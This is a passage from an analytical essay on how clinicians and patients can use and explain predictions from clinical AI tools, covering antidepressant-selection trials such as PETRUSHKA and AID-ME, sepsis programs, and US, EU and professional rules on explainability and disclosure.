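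Clinicians' trust in advice can depend on things unrelated to its quality. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 psychiatrists and trainees notes on a fictional patient with depression, each with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. They told about half the participants that an AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and the rest that a psychiatrist had. The text was the same, and some of it was deliberately wrong. Participants rated the summaries lower when they believed an AI had written them. They also rated the correct recommendations lower, but not the incorrect ones. The experiment recorded only opinions, so it can't show how many participants would have changed a prescription.

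Barbu and colleagues compared a chat program with a conventional dashboard for presenting the same explanations of a heart disease model. The five participants, who ranged from students to practising clinicians, saw advantages in both, and the three interviewed wanted a combination. Such studies help developers design a screen that people will use, but five participants are too few to show whether using it would make heart disease diagnoses more accurate.

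### Sepsis programs in daily use

Hospital clinicians already rely on some programs whose workings they can hardly see. Such programs are often used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment matters so much. Duke University Hospital introduced a deep-learning program called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team monitors the predictions and phones the emergency doctor about high-risk patients, and the doctor decides what to do. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts the treating clinicians, who then record whether they think the patient has sepsis.

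Clinicians' confidence in the programs came from familiar sources rather than from understanding the calculation. At Duke, the developers worked with the hospital's doctors and nurses from the beginning, tested the program on the hospital's own patients and left the diagnosis to the doctor. Clinicians who used TREWS came to trust it largely by seeing how it performed on patients they knew, and through colleagues whose judgement they respected. In both hospitals, the program prompted someone to examine the patient, which provided new evidence before anyone had to commit to a treatment.

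Emergency doctors interviewed about programs for heart failure gave similar reasons. In *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure*, they generally welcomed machine learning although they knew little about how it worked, and several mentioned their trust in their department's leaders or in the researchers. A few worried about bias, but none said this would stop them from using the program. Doctors in *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure* were a little more demanding. Some were uneasy about using something they did not fully understand and wanted to know which variables it included. They also wanted to learn what happened to their patients afterward. After the researchers explained how the model worked, only 8% of the doctors surveyed said they would not feel comfortable using one.

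Clinicians can keep this confidence in a program after the evidence no longer supports it. Maslej and colleagues cite interviews in which nurses and doctors were generally positive about a sepsis program but feared that clinicians would come to use their own judgement less and simply do what the program recommended. A respected colleague may also be wrong about a program, and a nurse more easily remembers a patient it caught than one it missed. The experience of these hospitals shows that clinicians will rely on a program without understanding its calculation. It doesn't show that explanations would have added nothing, because the hospitals didn't compare the same program with and without them.

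A psychiatrist would find it harder to build confidence in the same way. A patient whom Sepsis Watch flags in the morning may be visibly worse by evening or have a positive blood test the next day. A psychiatrist who prescribes drug A must wait weeks to learn whether the patient reaches remission, and never learns what would have happened on drug B. If the patient doesn't reach remission, that doesn't prove the program wrong, since the predicted chance of remission was only 29%.

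## What law, regulators and professional bodies require

American and European law place most of their requirements on the companies that develop prediction programs and the hospitals that use them. For a psychiatrist who sees a prediction of 29%, these rules mostly affect how much she can find out about it. She has few legal duties to understand it beyond her general duty to treat patients with reasonable skill.

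### The American test for decision support software

In the United States, software that helps doctors choose a treatment can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram, it must work with medical information, and it must offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

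This last criterion is the closest American federal law comes to requiring that doctors understand a model, but it is only a condition for an exemption. A developer that doesn't tell doctors enough to judge a recommendation for themselves can still sell the software as a device, subject to the FDA's requirements, which may include review before sale.

The Act doesn't define "basis". The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends giving doctors a plain-language account of the software's purpose, intended patients, inputs, underlying data and results in validation studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. Developers may describe their method in general terms, such as statistical modelling or machine learning. The guidance, issued in January, binds neither the agency nor developers.

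A doctor doesn't have to be able to follow the calculation, so a neural network with 200 features could meet these recommendations. Anyone can read the invented formula for remission, but it would not meet them because nobody has tested it.

In one of its examples, the FDA comes close to requiring that doctors understand the key clinical features. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and overall performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because doctors can't tell which facts it takes from the record or whether the developers tested it on separate data from a suitable mix of patients. Doctors also aren't told "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

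Another example is a program that ranks authorised treatments for depression by the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies, using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. Doctors can see which facts it uses, but they can't read the full studies or find out which ones best match the patient, and the program doesn't mention drug warnings. The FDA would regulate this program too. It would exempt a very similar chemotherapy program that supplies the missing information and the basis of its ranking, because doctors can inspect more of the evidence.

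The program in the consultation learned from individual patients' records, so it resembles the mammogram program more than the one for depression. Its developer would probably have to show the key variables behind the 29%. But the FDA doesn't specify whether doctors need to know the direction and size of each variable's effect, or how closely an explanation must match the model. A chart of Shapley values might be enough even if nobody had measured its fidelity.

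The FDA also expects doctors to understand what the inputs mean and accepted medical sources to support their relevance. For example, it does not intend to regulate a program that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but this exemption would not apply if the program also used genetic variants of no established relevance. The requirement protects doctors from artefacts, but it may also count against a genuine predictor that nobody can yet explain.

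Urgent decisions fall outside the exemption, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which increases under time pressure. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. Choosing between two antidepressants, by contrast, is usually not time-critical. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

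The FDA is considering more emphasis on tested performance for devices built on generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper that proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The discussion paper sets no requirements.

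### A federal label for predictive tools, and its withdrawal

Doctors often encounter predictive tools in the hospital's electronic record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for these systems. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems that offer a predictive tool have had to give users access to 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) includes among these facts who built and funded the tool, its intended use and known limits, the data it was trained on, and how well it performs. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) also lists the tool's validity and fairness in local data.

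The idea resembles the "model facts" label that Sendak, Gao and colleagues at Duke, where Sepsis Watch is in use, proposed in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020). The label would summarize for clinicians, on one page, what a model predicts, for whom, from which data, how accurately, and when not to use it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the federal version to a nutrition label.

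Developers must disclose whether a tool uses certain sensitive inputs, such as race, sex, social circumstances or pregnancy, but they don't have to give any feature's weight or direction. A doctor who read the whole label for the remission program would learn a good deal about its limits, but wouldn't learn that a failed drug lowers the prediction.

ONC has abolished the requirement in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all 31 items and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The old duties formally apply until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

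ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) adds that developers had told ONC most clinical users did not engage with the information.

Low use is weak evidence that the label was useless, because some doctors may never have had the chance to read it. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) explained that each customer, such as a hospital, decides who can see the information, and urged clinicians to make sure that their organisation gave them access. The people who choose and monitor a hospital's models may also need the label more than a doctor in a consultation does, and counting clinical users would miss them. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh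 in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement.

Developers may continue to publish labels voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. A large hospital system can do this more easily than a small psychiatric practice.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 treats an AI program as high-risk if EU law already regulates it as a medical device and requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions usually meets both conditions.

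Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk program transparent enough for deployers (here, hospitals) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Interpreting the output requires less than understanding how the model works. The instructions for use must cover the program's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups and its input data. They must also describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that the legislators expected some high-risk programs to have none. A stricter reading is possible, because a prediction of 29% is hard to interpret without knowing what it is based on.

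Article 14 requires the program to be designed so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate, understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the danger of over-reliance and disregard the output when necessary. A doctor should be able to do these things with a prediction, so an explanation that made her accept wrong recommendations more readily would work against the article, even if she found the explanation clear.

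Neither article binds medical device makers yet. Their obligations were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and a program is not listed simply because it is a medical device. The listed uses include triage of emergency patients and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. A patient whom a program ranked low in an emergency department might therefore have a right to an explanation, but the patient choosing an antidepressant probably would not. Article 86 is unlikely to have much practical effect before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for Annex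 III uses start.

### Whether a formula counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, may also give European patients the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision about them. The right applies when an organisation makes the decision solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

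A doctor who considers the 29% along with everything else she knows is not making a solely automated decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might conceivably apply to a clinic whose doctors almost always prescribe the top-ranked drug, though how it applies to medicine is unsettled.

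On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

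An interpretable model doesn't automatically satisfy this standard. The invented formula fits on one line, but a patient would have to understand log-odds to use it. She would learn more from being told that the program would have predicted 45% if no earlier drug had failed. Developers can produce such counterfactuals for neural networks too. But the Court's words "actually applied" imply that an explanation has to be true of the model, so a simplified account that doesn't match the model closely might not qualify.

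Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company can't refuse outright on that ground, but must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

### The American Medical Association's policies

Professional bodies can ask for more than the law does, although their policies don't bind developers. In June 2025, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that calls for explainable clinical AI tools. Under the policy's definition, these tools should provide explanations that doctors and other qualified people can interpret and act on. The definition doesn't require an interpretable model, so a post hoc explanation could meet it.

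The AMA also asks for evidence of performance, and says explainability should not replace other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. A model that lacked either good evidence or an explanation would therefore fail. London and others would not require an explanation, because they would accept an opaque model on the strength of trials. According to the report behind the AMA's policy, the clinician's training and expertise play no part in the decision when there is no explanation. That seems too strong, because a doctor given an unexplained prediction of 29% still knows the patient's other illnesses, her preferences and the side effects of both drugs.

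The policy also calls for an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, to judge whether a tool is explainable. This is sensible because developers have an interest in declaring their own products explainable. But if the third party checks only that doctors find an explanation readable, it may approve explanations that don't match the model, so it would also have to measure fidelity, for instance with deletion tests. The AMA plans to define the key terms with experts and other interested parties.

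In June 2026 the AMA adopted further policies, also reported in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Under these policies, decision support tools should give doctors information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". The AMA will work with medical societies, regulators and developers on standards for explainability, validation and "evidence attribution". The announcement doesn't set those standards, so doctors can't yet check a product against them. The demands on health insurers are more concrete. When AI contributes to a refusal of coverage, the AMA wants the insurer to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind the decision.

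### Whether doctors must tell patients

A doctor might have to tell her patient that a program influenced her recommendation and, separately, how the program arrived at its result. When courts developed the law of informed consent, they were mainly concerned with a treatment's risks and reasonable alternatives, and did not have either of these disclosures in mind.

In the leading British case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. A Californian case, *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), is closer to the 29%. The family of a man who had died of pancreatic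 cancer argued that his doctors should have given him the survival statistics for the disease. California's Supreme Court declined to make this a general duty and let juries decide which information was material to a patient's decision. On that reasoning, a Californian doctor doesn't automatically have to mention a predicted probability.

A patient could still argue that the use of a model is material. If the model's prediction persuaded the doctor to recommend drug A instead of drug B, many patients would want to know, particularly if nobody had tested the model on people like them. Disclosure also helps the patient correct mistakes in the model's data. She may be the only person who knows that she stopped her first antidepressant after ten days, but she has little reason to mention it unless she learns that the model has counted the drug as a failure. The report behind the AMA's 2025 policy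 bases disclosure on the patient's autonomy, which it says a company's intellectual property should not override.

One argument against requiring doctors to disclose their use of AI is that they don't list the other influences on their advice, such as a textbook or a conversation with a colleague. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen, in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), concluded that existing American law probably didn't generally require this disclosure. Disclosure might also lead patients to reject good advice. In a study by Maslej and colleagues, psychiatrists rated correct recommendations lower when they believed an AI had written them, and patients might react the same way. And if every alert and risk score in a hospital needed a notice, patients would soon stop reading the notices.

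These objections are strongest against a blanket notice. They are weaker when one prediction changed the doctor's advice, because the patient then has a specific reason to care about it. A duty to explain how the model reached its result needs limits, because requiring doctors to disclose the whole calculation would amount to a ban on opaque models, whose calculations nobody can follow. If the duty covered only the main inputs and the model's known limitations, the patient could still notice an error in the medical history the program used.

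Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. The law counts treatment recommendations drawn from a patient's record as a diagnostic purpose, so it would cover the program in the consultation. It doesn't require the doctor to explain how the program works.

In November 2026 the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main public insurance programmes, published a non-binding roadmap for clinical AI. According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), the agency states that patients should be informed about the use of clinical AI and consent to it. It also envisages replacing separate state rules with a national standard, which could eventually displace laws like the one in Texas.

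### What each text asks for

None of these texts requires an interpretable model. The FDA's guidance and the outgoing certification rule call mainly for information on inputs, limits and performance, and only the FDA mentions the variables that influenced a recommendation. Articles 13 and 14 and the AMA's policies do not specify what kind of explanation would suffice.

| Text | What it asks for | Who provides it, and to whom | Status in December 2026 |
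| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cures Act test, as the FDA reads it | Inputs, data, validation, limits and key variables | Developers who want the exemption, to clinicians | Act in force; guidance not binding |
| Federal certification rule | Purpose, some inputs, limits and performance | Developers of record systems, to users | Requirement ends on 28 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that people can interpret, with limits and performance | Developers, to hospitals and their staff | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
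| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployers, to affected people, for Annex III uses only | Little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied | Organisations that make solely automated decisions, to the person affected | In force |
| AMA policy of 2025 | Explanations doctors can act on, plus evidence of safety and efficacy | Developers, to doctors | Professional policy, no legal force |
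| AMA policy of 2026 | Standards for evidence, validation and explainability | The AMA, with regulators, medical societies and developers | Adopted in June 2026, no legal force |
| Texas Senate Bill 1188 | The fact that AI was used | Practitioners, to patients | In force |

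## Using a prediction when discussing treatment

The doctor still has to decide how to use a 29% chance of remission when discussing treatment, whatever the law requires her to disclose. Researchers have tested two prediction tools for antidepressants in real consultations. Both trials had encouraging results, but neither shows how much the doctor's understanding of the prediction matters.

### PETRUSHKA

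The PETRUSHKA trial, published in 2026, randomised 540 adults with depression to the tool or to usual care. By eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients in the PETRUSHKA group (17%) had stopped the prescribed antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in the usual care group. Fewer patients in the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%).

Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues chose this outcome because it reflects both how well a drug works and how well patients tolerate it (*Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression combining individual choices*, 2019). But patients may also keep taking a drug because they helped to choose it, and everyone in the consultation knew whether they were using the tool. The evidence on symptoms is weaker. At 24 weeks the average score on the PHQ-9, which patients fill in themselves, was 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 without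 it, but only 258 of the 540 patients provided a score. Assessors who did not know which patients had used the tool found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks (Psychiatric News Alert, *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool*, 2026).

Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression Combining Individual Choices*, describe how the tool makes its predictions. It first predicts how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, using a regression and a neural network fitted to the records of 187,757 patients in England who took that drug. It then adds the expected difference between fluoxetine and each other antidepressant, which comes from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants:

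> predicted outcome on drug X = predicted outcome on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

This design separates prognostic features from effect-modifying ones. Smoking, body mass index and childhood maltreatment are used only in the fluoxetine prediction, so they raise or lower the predicted severity by the same amount for every drug. Only features that also enter the second part, such as age, sex and the severity of certain symptoms, can change which drug has the best predicted effect. For side effects, the tool uses one odds ratio per drug for all patients. Patients differ in their predicted risk of nausea, but the drugs rank in the same order of risk for everyone.

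Much of the ranking's personalization may therefore come from the patient's preferences. Before seeing any drugs, patients rank the side effects they most want to avoid, and the tool gives these more weight. The editorial *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility* calls them "deal-breaker" side effects.

The tool also changed what doctors prescribed. Psychiatric News Alert reports that 52% of the usual care group received sertraline, whereas 81% of the PETRUSHKA group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. The tool's benefit could have come from its individual predictions, from asking patients what they wanted to avoid, or from prescribing those three drugs more often. A trial that compares the whole tool with usual care can't separate these explanations.

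### AID-ME

The other tool is a later version of Aifred, a neural network for choosing antidepressants. Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction*, trained it on data from 9,042 clinical trial participants. It uses 25 facts about a patient, mostly ratings of symptoms such as insomnia, guilt and anxiety, to predict the chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. Its AUC was 0.65 on patients held back for testing, compared with 0.5 for chance.

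*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) tested the program at nine sites in Canada and the United States. The trial randomised 47 clinicians rather than patients, because using the program with one patient might change how a clinician treated others. Clinicians in both groups were trained in a treatment guideline and received their patients' questionnaire results. The active group also had the network's predictions and a separate algorithm that applied the guideline to each patient's progress.

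The researchers analysed 61 patients. At the end of the study, 12 of the 42 patients in the active group (29%) were in remission, and none of the 19 in the control group were. The difference was statistically significant, but its significance depends heavily on there being no remissions in the control group. Benrimoh and colleagues say they would have expected about 10% of control patients to reach remission, or two of the 19. If that is the true rate, a group of 19 would still have no remissions about one time in seven. With two remissions, the comparison would have been 29% against 11%, which is not statistically significant in a trial this small.

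The statistical test also treated the 61 patients as independent, although they shared at most 27 clinicians, some of whom may get better results than others. The researchers stopped the trial early because they ran out of money. Many of them worked for or owned shares in Aifred Health, the company that developed the program. They call their results preliminary and want independent researchers to repeat the trial.

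### What the trials showed of the reasons

Clinicians who used Aifred saw a probability of remission for each drug, the patient's average probability across all ten treatments, and the 43% remission rate among the people in the training data. For each drug, they could also open a report listing the five features that most influenced the prediction, with the patient's answers to the corresponding questions.

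PETRUSHKA's users saw less about why the model made its predictions. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), patient and doctor saw the three highest-ranked drugs with their side effects and predicted efficacy. The entry doesn't mention any explanation of why a drug ranked first. The PETRUSHKA trial's *Participant Information Sheet* (2022) told patients that the predictions were based on characteristics such as age, sex and severity of symptoms, and on their preferences about side effects.

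Neither trial compared the same predictions with and without reasons, so neither can show what the reasons contributed. In AID-ME, even the predictions' contribution is hard to determine. The researchers intended clinicians to open the predictions at the first or second visit, and in the active group 67% did so at the first and 7% at the second. Clinicians kept using the guideline algorithm regularly, and 74% opened it at the third visit. The patients also did not know that some clinicians were receiving predictions, so the trial did not test an open discussion of the prediction.

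A trial could isolate the effect of explanations by giving every doctor PETRUSHKA's ranking but only half of them an explanation of it. If explanations reduced the proportion of patients who stop their drug from 17% to 12%, researchers would need about 770 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would be almost three times the size of the PETRUSHKA trial. Until someone runs it, the case for explanations in a consultation rests on what they enable a doctor to say and check. They do not guarantee better choices, since clinicians who saw key features in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment still followed wrong recommendations.

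### Stating the number and its uncertainty

When the doctor tells her patient that about 29 in 100 people with a similar prediction reached remission, she is making a claim about past patients. Only evidence of the model's performance can support that claim, because neither the list of key features nor the formula shows how often patients with such a prediction reached remission.

If a hospital tested the invented model and 58 of 200 patients with predictions near 29% reached remission, the observed rate would be 29%. But with only 200 patients, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 23% to 35%, so "about 3 in 10" conveys the result better than "29%". The patient also faces a larger uncertainty, because even a test on a million patients couldn't show whether she herself will reach remission.

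Aifred's predictions were reasonably well calibrated in the test data. When Benrimoh and colleagues grouped patients with similar predictions, the predicted and observed remission rates differed by about 3 percentage points on average and 9 at most. But those patients came from the same collection of trials as the training data, in which 43% reached remission. In AID-ME, only 29% of patients in the active group did. Most had recurrent depression, and all attended psychiatric services. The lower rate is a good reason to check the predictions in such a clinic before quoting them to patients, although it doesn't prove that they were too high, since the model may have predicted lower chances of remission for these patients.

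Andrea Cipriani, who led the PETRUSHKA trial, told HCPLive that the big challenge is using predictions for people unlike those in the original data, and warned against trusting any tool automatically. In internal testing, PETRUSHKA's predictions of depression severity on fluoxetine had an average error of 4.56 points, presumably on the PHQ-9, the scale used in those records. If a patient's predicted score were 7, a final score of 3 (remission) or 11 (moderate depression) would not be surprising.

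The patient may also ask how soon they might reach remission. The invented formula doesn't include a time frame, so even a doctor who knew it by heart would have to find out whether the researchers measured remission after six weeks or six months.

### Saying what the number rests on

A patient who asks where the number comes from may be asking about the data or about her own case. In the interviews about the heart-pump program, patients and physicians cared more about where the data came from than about how the algorithm computed its result. For Aifred, a doctor could answer that the estimate comes from about 9,000 adults with moderate or severe depression in drug trials, mostly in North America and Western Europe. To give this answer, the doctor needs the study's description but doesn't need to understand how the network works.

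To explain why this patient's number is low or high, the doctor needs to know the key clinical features and whether each one raised or lowered it. Without the direction, a doctor can easily claim more than the report supports, as a sample Aifred report for escitalopram shows. Its top feature was a question about gastrointestinal symptoms. Benrimoh and colleagues call this interesting, because patients tolerate escitalopram well and this patient had significant stomach trouble. A doctor might tell the patient that the program favours escitalopram because it is gentle on the stomach.

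The report doesn't support that statement. The network was trained to predict remission, not side effects, and as Benrimoh and colleagues describe it, the report doesn't show whether the stomach symptoms raised or lowered the prediction. Gastrointestinal symptoms were also on the list for duloxetine, so their presence can't explain why one drug did better than the other. The doctor can safely say that the program used the patient's stomach symptoms. With an interpretable model, she could also say how much they changed the estimate.

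The clinician also has to avoid implying that a feature causes the outcome. She can say that people who are out of work recover less often on this drug, because that describes the data. Neither the feature list nor the formula supports telling a patient that unemployment is holding back their recovery.

### Judging whether the prediction fits the patient

To judge whether a prediction fits a patient, a doctor needs to know which facts the model uses and which patients the researchers studied. Aifred has no input for earlier antidepressants or employment. If the doctor used it for the patient in the consultation, the estimate would be the same whether or not a drug had already failed. A doctor who saw only the probability and the AUC would have no reason to suspect this.

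PETRUSHKA takes earlier antidepressant use into account. But the trial excluded people with an alcohol use disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, pregnant women, and anyone for whom two or more antidepressants had already failed during the current episode. If the patient's drinking amounts to a disorder, the trial doesn't show whether the tool would help her. The doctor can still use PETRUSHKA to start a discussion of side effects, but shouldn't tell this patient that a trial has shown it works for people like her.

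The patient can help check the inputs. Aifred's report shows her answers beside the five features, so she may notice that she misread a question about sleep. In the invented model, the most useful question to ask her is how long she took the earlier drug. If she stopped after ten days, the doctor needs only the developers' definition of a failed drug to see that the entry is wrong. To work out the new estimate, the doctor needs the formula, a program that allows the entry to be changed, or at least the rule that each failed drug halves the odds.

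### Explaining a disagreement

Disagreements with a program are easiest to explain when the doctor knows something that the program doesn't use. Aifred most often predicts the highest chance of remission for escitalopram, and Benrimoh and colleagues note that the program can't adapt its predictions after a treatment fails. If a patient has already taken escitalopram for three months without benefit, the program may still rank it first. The doctor can tell her that the prediction doesn't take into account that she has tried it, and suggest something else. She can follow this reasoning without understanding neural networks.

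The discussion is harder if the doctor expects venlafaxine to work better but can't say why. She can honestly tell the patient that her impression differs from the estimate and that she doesn't know which is more accurate. To say more, she needs evidence of how often doctors like her are right when they overrule the program, and that evidence is rarely available.

According to Psychiatric News Alert, the PETRUSHKA tool helped more in Brazil and the UK, where doctors used it in primary care, than in Canada, where they used it in psychiatric care. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists may be better at tailoring treatment without the tool because they have experience with more antidepressants. If so, a general practitioner has less reason than a psychiatrist to overrule the tool's ranking. But the countries' patients and health systems also differ, so this comparison is much weaker evidence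 than the randomised one.

### Comparing treatments: the case of Emma

The fictional patients in the study by Kleinerman and colleagues show why a good prediction isn't enough to choose a treatment. One of them, Emma, is a middle-aged professional with moderate to severe depression who is very worried about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. The researchers made up the probabilities for her, based on the literature and expert judgement.

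| Drug | Remission | Sexual dysfunction | Weight gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sertraline | 46% | 25% | 5% |
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Escitalopram | 42% | 17% | 3% |
| Mirtazapine | 41% | 3% | 50% |
| Bupropion | 39% | 5% | 1.2% |

If 100 patients like Emma took sertraline and another 100 took bupropion, 7 more would reach remission on sertraline and 20 more would have sexual problems. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the side effect would be for Emma compared with missing remission. Let k stand for this ratio. If k is 0.5, she considers sexual dysfunction half as bad as not reaching remission. Sertraline is then better for her if

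> 7 > 20 × k

and therefore if k is below 0.35. Two women with identical symptoms, histories and predictions can reasonably choose different drugs because one has a k of 0.2 and the other a k of 0.6.

The score for each of the five drugs can be its remission rate minus k times the sum of its rates for the two side effects that worry Emma.

| Drug | k = 0.1 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
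| Sertraline | 43.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| Venlafaxine | 42.4 | 39.1 | 34.1 |
| Escitalopram | 40.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 |
| Mirtazapine | 35.7 | 25.1 | 9.2 |
| Bupropion | 38.4 | 37.1 | 35.3 |

The best drug changes from sertraline to venlafaxine to bupropion as side effects matter more to Emma. The value of k depends on what she wants, so a doctor who hasn't asked her can only guess it. No feature list, formula or trial of the model can supply it, and neither can understanding every weight in the network.

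The calculation is crude because it ignores that sexual dysfunction may go away if Emma stops the drug, and that she can try another one if she doesn't reach remission. The predictions are also uncertain. If sertraline's real advantage over bupropion were 3 points instead of 7, sertraline would be the better choice only for k below 0.15. The doctor can ask Emma whether she would accept 20 more chances in 100 of sexual problems for 7 more chances in 100 of recovery, so she doesn't need to give a value for k.

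Kleinerman and colleagues compared three ways of helping physicians with such trade-offs. One display showed only the probabilities, another ranked the drugs using weights chosen by three senior psychiatrists, and the third let physicians set the weights themselves with sliders. The 22 physicians rated the sliders most useful, at an average of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the experts' weights and 3.27 for the probabilities alone. One participant objected that experts' weights "are no substitute for engaging patients in their own care".

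Kleinerman and colleagues also report that physicians changed their initial choice most often with the sliders, in 33.3% of cases, compared with 26.3% for probabilities alone and 15.8% for the experts' weights. Since the researchers had an initial choice for only 56 cases, these percentages must correspond to about 6 of 18, 5 of 19 and 3 of 19. The differences could easily be due to chance, and nobody judged whether the new choices were better. The physicians were also setting weights for a fictional patient. If a doctor moves the sliders without asking Emma, the doctor's preferences replace the experts', and Emma's are still left out.

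The first version of PETRUSHKA lets patients decide which side effects matter most, but not how much side effects count overall. Efficacy, the chance of continuing the drug and side effects each make up one third of a drug's score, even for a patient who would put up with almost anything to recover. The tool also treats the three parts as independent, but people often stop a drug because of its side effects, so side effects probably count for more than a third. A doctor who knows about these weights can tell a patient who cares most about recovery to look at the efficacy figures instead of the overall ranking.

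### Whether the difference between drugs is real

Emma's choice also assumes that taking sertraline instead of bupropion would raise her chance of remission from 39% to 46%. This causal claim needs evidence from comparisons of similar patients. PETRUSHKA estimates the differences between drugs from randomised trials, which assigned patients to drugs by chance.

Aifred also learned from trial data, but its developers pooled patients from many studies, so a drug may look better because it was tested in people who were easier to treat. One of the studies was the first stage of STAR\*D, a large American study that gave every patient citalopram. If those patients were sicker than the people in company trials of escitalopram, citalopram would look worse than it is. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that escitalopram's high ranking agrees with earlier analyses of randomised trials, which makes this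 less of a concern for that drug. That agreement doesn't show that the predicted differences between drugs are right for an individual patient.

A ranking can also make a doctor forget the treatments that aren't on it. PETRUSHKA covers only drugs. Aifred's guideline algorithm includes psychotherapy, but the program gives no probability for it because its developers lacked the data. The doctor should mention psychotherapy anyway and explain that the lack of a figure doesn't mean it is unlikely to work.

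### Advising the patient what to change

Patients often want to know how to improve their chances, but a prediction model is a poor source of such advice. Benrimoh and colleagues varied one feature at a time and found that Aifred's predicted chance of remission rose as weight loss became more severe. They consider this plausible because earlier research found that depressed patients who had lost weight responded better to fluoxetine. A doctor still would not advise a depressed patient to eat less to make her antidepressant work better.

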